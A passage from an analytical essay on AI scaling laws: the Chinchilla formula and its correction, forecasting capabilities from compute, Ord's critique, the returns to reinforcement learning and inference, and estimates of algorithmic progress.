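The disagreement came largely from how the two teams scheduled adjustments to the parameters during training. These adjustments are large at first and smaller later, on a schedule set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and judged shorter runs by readings taken partway through. Those readings came before the small final adjustments, so they made short runs look worse than they would have been with their own schedules. This led the team to underestimate how well models do with less data,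 and eventually to favour larger models over more data. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also tested both recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP, and their 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed Kaplan's.

By then several companies had followed the older rule. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3, but was trained on about the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about as much compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times the text. It beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried. So for two years, developers had relied on a scaling law that correctly predicted that loss would fall smoothly, but led them to train models that were too large for their compute on too little text.

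The DeepMind team fitted its results to a formula with a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

The symbols have these meanings and fitted values:

- *L* is the loss, which for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, averaged over the text.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* = 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have.
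- *A* = 406.4 and α = 0.34 determine how much loss comes from the model having a limited number of parameters.
- *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28 determine how much loss comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The last two terms of the formula add up to the reducible loss.

### A hundredfold increase, worked through

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, is a convenient starting point. At that size, the parameter term is 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. The reducible loss is therefore 0.247, and the total loss is 1.937.

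Multiplying both parameters and data by 10 raises training compute from 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the estimate for GPT-4. The parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.91. The reducible loss falls by about half, to 0.124, but the total loss falls by only 6%, to 1.814.

These coefficients contain a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit at Epoch AI. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper by reading the position and colour of each dot in the image file, and found that the published formula didn't fit those points well. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because of the way it combined the errors. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made things worse, adding about 13% to the data term for a typical dataset. The published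 ranges of uncertainty were also far too narrow, and would have needed around 600,000 training runs to justify. The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ *D*^0.3658

| | Published: before | Published: after | Corrected: before | Corrected: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
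| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.124 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Total loss | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.974 | 1.886 |
| Fall in reducible loss | | 50% | | 56% |
| Fall in total loss | | 6.3% | | 4.4% |

After the correction, a hundredfold increase removes a larger share of the reducible loss, but there is less reducible loss to begin with, so total loss falls by less. The increase raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens from 13.9% to 15.2%.

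Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts a fall of 21% for the same increase in compute, about five times as much. Most of that difference comes from where the scale-up starts. For a small model with 250 million parameters and 5 billion tokens, the corrected formula predicts that a hundredfold increase lowers the total loss by 22%, almost the same as the 2020 formula. Reducible loss made up a large share of the total in models of that size, and it shrank at a steady rate, so the total seemed to follow a simple power law. In a model as big as Chinchilla, most of the loss is irreducible. A second hundredfold increase would lower the total by only another 2%.

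Developers can divide the compute unevenly between model size and data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Companies therefore often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. With the corrected coefficients, keeping the model at 70 billion parameters and spending the whole hundredfold increase on data would lower the loss by 3.1% instead of 4.4%. That gives up less than a third of the improvement and keeps the cost of each answer the same. It would also take 140 trillion tokens, and a developer might not be able to find that much good text.

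### How far the curve can be trusted

The worked example is a long extrapolation. In one of their main sets of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and varied the size of the model, with budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The scaled-up model in the example uses about 20,000 times the largest of those budgets. Chinchilla's training compute was between these two amounts, and the model did as well as they had hoped, but they had only one other run of that size to compare it with. They also saw the relation between compute and loss bend slightly as models grew, but left the bend out of their formula.

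The loss floor, *E*, is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.03, and the scaled-up model's reducible loss is only 0.069, so an error of that size could change the remaining room for improvement by more than two-fifths. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is also compatible with a best ratio of tokens to parameters anywhere from 4 to 40.

A good theory could partly make up for this by explaining the shape of the curves. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) say in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* that explanations from first principles are still limited even in simple settings. They derived the exact curve for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it and has limited room to represent the vocabulary. Their explanation starts from the fact that a few words are very common and many are rare. A model with little capacity can get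 the common cases right. Each increase in capacity then adds rarer cases, which reduce the average error by less. When word frequencies follow a power law, the error can too. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

If that account also applies to large models, forecasters have slightly more reason to expect the trend to continue, because text won't run out of rare patterns at any particular model size. But a model that looks at one previous token is far simpler than GPT-4, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the next hundredfold increase will stay on the curve.

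### Whether lower loss means greater ability

A fall of a few percent in loss can come with a noticeable improvement in capability, as a comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher roughly illustrates. On a collection of web pages, Chinchilla's loss was 3.5% lower than Gopher's, which is similar to the 4.4% fall that the corrected formula predicts for a hundredfold increase. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A group of professional-grade forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

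The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and was trained on over four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can improve while a particular skill gets worse.

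OpenAI tried to forecast programming skill directly. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and training compute but includes a curve for programming. According to Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), OpenAI took 23 problems from the third-easiest of six difficulty levels in a programming test and had models of different sizes attempt each problem many times. It then averaged the logarithms of the success rates on each problem, and these averages followed a power law in compute. This is better evidence than a forecast of loss, because customers pay for working programs, but the success is narrow because it covers only 23 fairly easy problems that OpenAI chose itself.

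Other abilities seemed impossible to forecast this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the small models' results. This would make it harder to decide whether to pay for a scale-up, because the most valuable new skill might appear without warning or not at all.

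Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. Lohn illustrated the point with multiplication. A model writes the answer one digit at a time, and the usual test marks an answer wrong if any digit is wrong. If the answer has ten digits and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, then at 50% per digit it gets about 0.1% of answers right. At 80% it gets 11%, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Accuracy on single digits can therefore rise steadily while accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

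The reply is convincing about the arithmetic, and it gives forecasters a method, which is to identify the steps in a task and track the success rate of each. But the jumps still matter. Someone who needs the product of two large numbers can't use an answer with only eight of ten digits correct, so the all-or-nothing score often determines how useful the model is. Many tasks are also harder to divide into steps. Lohn gave the examples of a best-selling novel and original malware, and called for research on how to split such tasks into steps that follow a power law. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as hard to foresee from smaller models.

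### Forecasting test scores from compute

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examined how far ahead benchmark scores can be forecast. It fitted a curve to the models in a family that were trained with less compute, then compared the curve's predictions with the actual scores of the models trained with the most. Like OpenAI, it predicted the logarithm of the pass rate, and it repeated the comparison with lower and lower limits on the compute of the models used for fitting. For the models and benchmark studied, forecasts were useful when the largest model used for fitting had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When the gap was wider, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

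A developer with a good set of smaller models may therefore be able to forecast how its next hundredfold scale-up will perform on a familiar kind of test, but has little basis for forecasting the one after it. Shulman's confidence in 2021 also extended about one hundredfold scale-up ahead.

Other studies are more optimistic about how far forecasts can reach, though each addressed an easier problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple formula could predict accuracy on standard tests directly from training FLOP, without first predicting the loss. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) added the amount of text in the prompt as a second input. Its formula was fitted to versions of Meta's Llama 2 that could take longer prompts, and it also worked well for other models across three orders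 of magnitude in compute. But those models already existed, and a model's score is easier to predict when you know how much relevant text is in its prompt.

Averages can also hide tasks that don't follow the pattern. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) looked at 66 tasks and found that some improved steadily with scale, others levelled off, and a few got worse. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, was wrong by 3.56 percentage points on average. A neural network trained to make the forecasts reduced the average error to 1.99 points, but it was given each model's accuracy so far, which is easier than forecasting a model that nobody has started to train. An average error of 3.56 points is nearly half the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher on MMLU, so even a decent forecast can leave a buyer unsure whether an improvement will be large or modest.

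Later training loosens the relation further. Two models with the same pretraining compute can get very different scores depending on what their developers do afterwards, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The same review notes that when published models are plotted against compute, training on material similar to the test can make scores look more predictable than they are. Pretraining curves therefore work best within one company, which can hold its later training fixed. The relation is much noisier when outsiders compare models from different companies.

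### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that these laws are evidence of how badly AI scales. He defined accuracy as 1 divided by the loss and took the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues. Accuracy then grows with the twentieth root of compute. Turned around, the compute required grows with the twentieth power of the accuracy:

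compute = constant × accuracy²⁰

Doubling the accuracy takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. The corresponding factor is 2¹¹ (about 2,000) for data and 2¹³ (about 8,000) for parameters. Computer scientists would normally give up on a method whose compute, data and parameter requirements grew that fast. Ord added that the DeepMind curves look even worse, because they bend away from a power law toward smaller gains. He also remarked that in most of life, nobody would be impressed by a noticeably better result that took 70 times the resources, which was the increase at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

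Ord is right about how much compute it takes to lower the loss, but his measure understates the returns because it includes irreducible loss, which no method could remove. Under the corrected formula, infinite compute and data would lower Chinchilla's loss by only 8%, so the 4.4% reduction from a hundredfold increase is more than half of what is possible. Reducible loss halves each time compute grows about 50-fold, which is still a large increase but far smaller than a factor of a million.

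The loss is also a poor guide to the value of the improvement, as Ord emphasized. He thought that financial returns might rise much faster than technical quality, so scaling could be very profitable even if accuracy improved slowly. Perhaps returns would rise so fast that each additional dollar earns more than the last. In that case a few companies would each invest as much as they could, a pattern that closely resembles the AI industry. The founders of the leading companies could see that a big firm could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that the result might be a machine able to do more than half of all human work.

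Small improvements can matter because they accumulate over long pieces of work. In the worked example, loss falls by 0.088 per token. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 88, so the larger model gives the whole passage a probability about 10³⁸ times higher. Improvements also accumulate over tasks with many steps. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of getting through 69 of them. If its error rate fell in the same proportion as the reducible loss, to 0.44%, it would have an even chance of getting through 157 steps, more than twice as many.

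Nobody has shown that mistakes on real tasks fall in proportion to reducible loss, and some of the 66 tasks in the New York University study did not improve. Even if the assumption holds, doubling the length of job a model can complete is far less than the growth in METR's time horizon since GPT-4. Pretraining on this curve can account for only a small part of that growth, and the rest must come from other sources, such as better methods, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

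### A forecast from 2023

Lohn used OpenAI's programming curve to forecast performance from training cost. He assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train and converted the logarithms back into the chance that a program would work. A $10 million model would succeed about 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, a $1 billion model only about 80%, and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. A hundredfold increase in spending, from $10 million to $1 billion, would cut the failure rate from 36% to about 20%. That is proportionally similar to the fall in reducible loss, and many businesses would see it as a poor deal.

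Results had already challenged the forecast when CSET published it. By November 2023, a system built on GPT-4 had scored 94.4% on the full set of problems, compared with 67% for GPT-4 alone. Lohn calculated that reaching 94.4% through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. He concluded that inventive use of existing models was then improving results faster than bigger models could, and he expected combining the two to work even better.

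Since then, the price of the most expensive known training run has risen roughly tenfold, which should have added about six percentage points according to Lohn's curve. Anyone relying on that number would have been badly unprepared for models that can complete programming work lasting hours. Part of the problem is that scores on a set of short problems can't exceed 100%, so a model near that ceiling can keep improving at longer and harder work without its score reflecting it.

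Lohn's prediction about the growth of compute was more accurate. He thought it unlikely that anyone could keep up the pace of the 2010s, and growth has stayed slower. His curve for pass rates still hasn't been fairly tested, because no developer has published results for an otherwise unchanged GPT-4 trained at ten times the cost.

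## What changed when developers turned to reinforcement learning and inference

Since late 2024, developers have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference, rather than pretraining. The costs and benefits of a hundredfold increase are different for each of the three. The change is clearest at OpenAI, which did a much larger pretraining run and then, six months later, produced a better model with less compute.

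### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4. That is half of a hundredfold scale-up on a logarithmic scale. Many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it gave no exact figures. That comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from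 about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

One reason Epoch AI gave for the smaller run was that post-training (everything after pretraining, and now largely RL) had better returns. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The size of the saving varies between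 benchmarks, and the estimate is based on limited data.

The second reason was that OpenAI couldn't scale up post-training fast enough to use as much compute as it had used for GPT-4.5. RL needs good problems, which take time to design, and a lot of experimenting, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI was also short of chips. One estimate is that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months.

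GPT-5 is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working, and much stronger evidence that a developer with limited chips and a deadline had found an alternative that needed less compute.

### Whether GPT-6 resumed the trend

Post-training was growing too fast to remain a small share of training compute. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cited, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then substantially raise the total compute needed for training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

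GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and no public estimate of its training compute seems to exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in both pretraining and RL but gives no amounts. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model's training was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number and said the chips were from the Grace Blackwell generation.

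This is enough for a rough calculation. A chip of that generation can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them were busy 40% of the time for 90 days, they would do

10⁵ × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That would be about 37 times GPT-4's compute. According to Brockman, GPT-4.5 used no more than 100,000 chips. They were probably from the previous generation, which is about 2.5 times slower, so a run of the same length would have given GPT-4.5 at most 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's forecast was so probably right. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the Astra run lasted, how fully it used the chips or how the compute was divided between pretraining and RL. On the same assumptions, a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken nearly eight months, or about half that if OpenAI used a faster, less precise number format throughout.

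### How extra attempts and longer answers help

In a common form of RL, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

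More attempts help most with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and a 99% chance in 512. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide an RL budget between attempts per problem, problems per batch and rounds of training. Using about 120,000 hours of H200 chip time, they found that the best number of attempts grows with the budget and then levels off. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when they tried 2,048. They argue that this levelling off is to be expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, so a developer will probably need new problems too to make good use of a hundred times as much compute.

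Reinforcement learning (RL) gets far less information from each operation than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token of text, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

More inference compute can improve a model's answers without further training. A reasoning model writes out its working, which lets it solve a problem in steps, correct mistakes and start again. Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra, with the same parameters each time, at 43 on its index of general ability at the lowest reasoning setting, 52 at medium and 57 at the maximum. Most of the improvement comes by the medium setting, a first sign that returns to inference compute also diminish.

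Reinforcement learning (RL) and inference are closely linked, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Toby Ord found that most of the first reasoning models' advantage over ordinary models came from reasoning for about 30 times as long. The RL that made this possible added only about 1% to the cost of training.

### Ord's comparison of RL with inference

In October 2025, Ord compared the two kinds of scaling using OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The charts cover o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and its successor, o3.

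| What increased | Increase | Rise in AIME score | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL compute, o1 | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16 to 17 |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 together | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15 to 16 |

Each tenfold increase in RL gained about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference. RL therefore needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement:

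equivalent increase in inference = √(increase in RL)

An increase in RL compute is worth roughly its square root in inference compute, so a 10-fold increase in RL is worth about 3-fold in inference, and a 10,000-fold increase about 100-fold. Earlier estimates suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the step between GPT generations, takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since 1,000 is the square root of a million, Ord concluded that RL compute would have to grow about a million times to match that step. Developers' RL up to then had at most doubled the cost of training, because it started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would cost nearly a million times as much, which no one can afford.

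Some of the assumptions behind this are fragile. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer that each covered about two orders of magnitude. He also assumed that the nearly straight lines were the middle of a longer S-curve, and that one company's results on one exam would carry over to other work. He found some support elsewhere. On several benchmarks, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar, but this confirms the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

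The million-fold figure is much less secure than the comparison with inference, because it multiplies one rough estimate by another. If RL were two-thirds as effective as inference per order of magnitude, instead of half, the increase needed would be about 32,000-fold. An increase that large is still very unattractive, but a modest error in the slope can change the answer by a factor of about 30. Ord's rule describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, and a better RL method could change the slope.

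Several replies, mostly about GPT-4.5, disputed his view that pretraining had already stalled. One critic pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as the original GPT-4 on SWE-bench, the test of software repairs, which looks like a normal improvement for a model of its size. Another, Vladimir Nesov, argued that people had compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong models. By 2025 its competitors included models with perhaps a third of its compute, so users were judging a threefold increase, which is weak evidence about a hundredfold one.

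Ord answered that GPT-4 had been so much better than its predecessor that researchers needed new benchmarks, and that nothing similar happened with GPT-4.5. He also asked why OpenAI hadn't turned its most expensive model into a reasoning model if it thought the model was good. One explanation, from a comment by Nesov, is that a very large model was hard to run for long chains of reasoning on the servers available at the time. Each server held about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, while the racks that began to replace them in 2025 hold nearly 14.

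Ord gave the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would hardly become more capable. He suspected that adding ever more ordinary web text has a similar effect on a model already trained on most books. He did not claim that the scaling law for loss had failed.

I think the critics have the stronger argument on this narrower point, because GPT-4.5 was a tenfold scale-up, it never got the later training that its competitors had, and it improved substantially on the original GPT-4. But given the competition, both its users and OpenAI had good reason to be disappointed.

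Capability has also kept rising since Ord wrote. GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months after GPT-5, scored 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This doesn't refute Ord, because he had allowed for one more jump from RL while it still took little compute, and the gain may have come from larger pretraining, better methods or longer reasoning. But it makes it harder to argue that developers had run out of ways to use more compute.

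### What controlled experiments have found

Ord had to work from a company's charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the experiments themselves, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of the team worked at Meta or had done the work there. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 to measure progress, and fitted the pass rate to an S-curve:

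*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the pass rate after *C* units of RL compute, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling on the pass rate, *C*mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *B* is how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000. Their best method had a ceiling of 0.61.

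The value of a hundredfold increase on this curve depends almost entirely on where it starts. Khatri and colleagues measured *B* at about 2 in one set of comparisons. With that value, a run with a tenth of *C*mid gets 1% of the possible gain, and a run with ten times *C*mid gets 99%. That hundredfold increase adds 98% of the possible gain, and the next one adds less than 1%. In pretraining, by contrast, each hundredfold increase removes a similar proportion of the reducible loss.

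The ceiling is specific to a model, method and set of problems, though, and developers can raise it. In early tests, doing the model's final calculations with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which extra compute could not have done. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

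Other teams have since tried different models and tasks. Tan, Geng and colleagues (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025) applied RL to 63 models with up to 72 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) built small models that learned chess from human games and then from puzzles, which let the team vary pretraining and RL together. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on coding and planning as well. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026) trained agents to play two video games instead of training language models.

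| Study | Curve fitted | How far the forecast was tested | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | S-curve | 2× the compute used for fitting | Pass rate of 0.61 |
| Tan and colleagues | Power law | From models of up to 32 billion parameters to one of 72 billion | None fitted, but efficiency gains shrink above 32 billion parameters |
| Shen and colleagues | Straight line against the logarithm of compute | Main runs stopped before levelling off | Could not be identified |
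| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | S-curve and straight line | Nearly 2× | One of two runs levelled off |
| Zheng and colleagues | Straight line against the logarithm of compute | Up to 100× | None fitted |

A short stretch in the middle of an S-curve is almost straight, so the curves are less contradictory than they look. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the two shapes were often nearly indistinguishable over the range they used for fitting. When they extended training, results for the model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while results for the one also trained on some coding problems began to level off. Even with an excellent fit, a developer may not know whether the next large scale-up will be worth the money.

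In the language-model studies that extended a run, the forecasts reached only about twice the compute used for fitting, while the video-game study reached a hundredfold. Zheng and colleagues compared agents with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and in one game the rating rose by about 224 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add about 448 points, enough on the usual Elo scale for the stronger agent to beat the weaker one about 93% of the time. But their largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, and ordinary game scores were much harder to forecast than Elo. Zheng and colleagues don't believe that every RL task has a scaling law.

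The chess experiments are the most relevant to Ord's calculation, which treats the return on RL as fixed. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining started RL at a higher level and improved faster during it. The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. They saw a similar effect of pretraining in a language model trained on mathematical text. If that also happens in frontier models, a larger pretraining run would make the RL after it more productive, and developers would have reason to scale both.

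Skills learned through RL do not always transfer to other kinds of work. Tan and colleagues found steady improvement on unseen mathematics problems but hardly any on programming and science questions, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the effects outside mathematics depended on the model and the task. Pretraining on general text improves many abilities at once, whereas a developer who relies on RL may have to buy problems and compute for each kind of work that customers want.

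RL can also make a model more consistent without widening the range of problems it can solve. On several mathematics tests, the models in that study got more answers right on the first try after RL but solved fewer problems when allowed 1,024 tries. On a planning task that had been very hard for one of the models, RL raised its first-try success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. A customer who needs one dependable answer benefits in both cases, but only the planning result suggests that more RL is bringing harder work within reach.

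### Paying once and paying for every answer

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a larger base model costs a lot up front but improves the answers to all future queries, whereas extra reasoning costs money with every answer. The same improvement can therefore be cheap or expensive depending on how much people use the model.

Suppose that, at Ord's exchange rate, a tenfold increase in RL improves a model roughly as much as making every answer three times as long. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining costs $200 million and RL starts at $2 million, so the tenfold increase would add $18 million. Tripling the length of answers would add twice the present cost of serving customers. RL would therefore be cheaper if serving the model over its lifetime, at its present answer length, would cost more than about $9 million, half of the extra training cost.

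| Increase in RL spending | Extra training cost | Total training cost multiplies by | RL is cheaper if the serving bill exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million to $20 million | $18 million | 1.1 | $9 million |
| $20 million to $200 million | $180 million | 1.8 | $90 million |
| $200 million to $2 billion | $1.8 billion | 5.5 | $900 million |
| $2 billion to $20 billion | $18 billion | 9.2 | $9 billion |

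The first two steps together increase RL a hundredfold but only double the cost of training, so almost any company with a popular model should take them. The next two increase RL another hundredfold and, according to Ord's rule, bring the same improvement, but they multiply the cost of training by about 50. Few models could justify that expense, especially if a better one will replace them within a year.

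Longer reasoning has commercial advantages not shown in the table. A developer can use it only for difficult questions and charge customers for it, so it earns revenue as it incurs the cost, rather than committing billions of dollars before finding out whether the product sells. But customers must wait longer, and each must think the better answer is worth the higher price. Someone might pay $100 instead of $1 for a correct legal analysis, but not for a restaurant recommendation.

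Scaling up pretraining also increases the compute needed each time the model is used. Under balanced scaling, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute makes the model about ten times as large, so each token it writes takes about ten times as much compute. RL leaves the model the same size, though it often encourages longer answers. The compute needed to run a larger model may be another reason OpenAI preferred a smaller one for GPT-5. Epoch AI wasn't sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could also have trained a small model to imitate a large one and served customers with the small one.

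## How much of the gain comes from scale

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so not every gain comes from scale. The second premise is only that scale caused much of the improvement and will keep doing so. This is hard to test because compute grew while methods improved for most of the past decade.

### Measuring better methods

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much they reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. They collect many models' results, training compute and release dates, and fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and date. They then use the formula to estimate how much less compute a model released a year later needs for the same performance. If it needs a third as much, methods improved threefold that year.

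Suppose training compute grows 5× a year, which is Epoch AI's trend, and methods improve 3× a year. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15× a year. Because the two gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

compute's share = ln 5 ÷ ln 15 = 1.609 ÷ 2.708 = 59%

methods' share = ln 3 ÷ ln 15 = 1.099 ÷ 2.708 = 41%

At these rates, physical compute grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years, and methods improve 23-fold over the same period. Effective compute therefore grows 2,300-fold, and anyone comparing models from before and after may credit the whole gain to the increase in physical compute.

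The gain from methods is the residual improvement that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. The methods residual also includes the effects of anything missing from the formula, such as better data or longer reasoning.

### The estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and let time multiply the parameters and data in the Chinchilla formula:

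*L* = *A* ÷ (*N* × *g*^*t*)^α + *B* ÷ (*D* × *h*^*t*)^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly gains in how efficiently models use parameters and data. The fit leaves out the irreducible loss because the data weren't sufficient to estimate it. A later model behaves as if it had more parameters and training text than it does, so effective compute grows by a factor of *g* × *h* a year even on the same hardware. The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8.4 months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The 95% confidence interval is 1.8× to 6.3× a year.

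At this rate, methods contributed a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold, so compute's share on a logarithmic scale is 58%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, scaling up parameters and data explained 60% to 95% of the improvement, including 81% between a 2012 network and GPT-3 and 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

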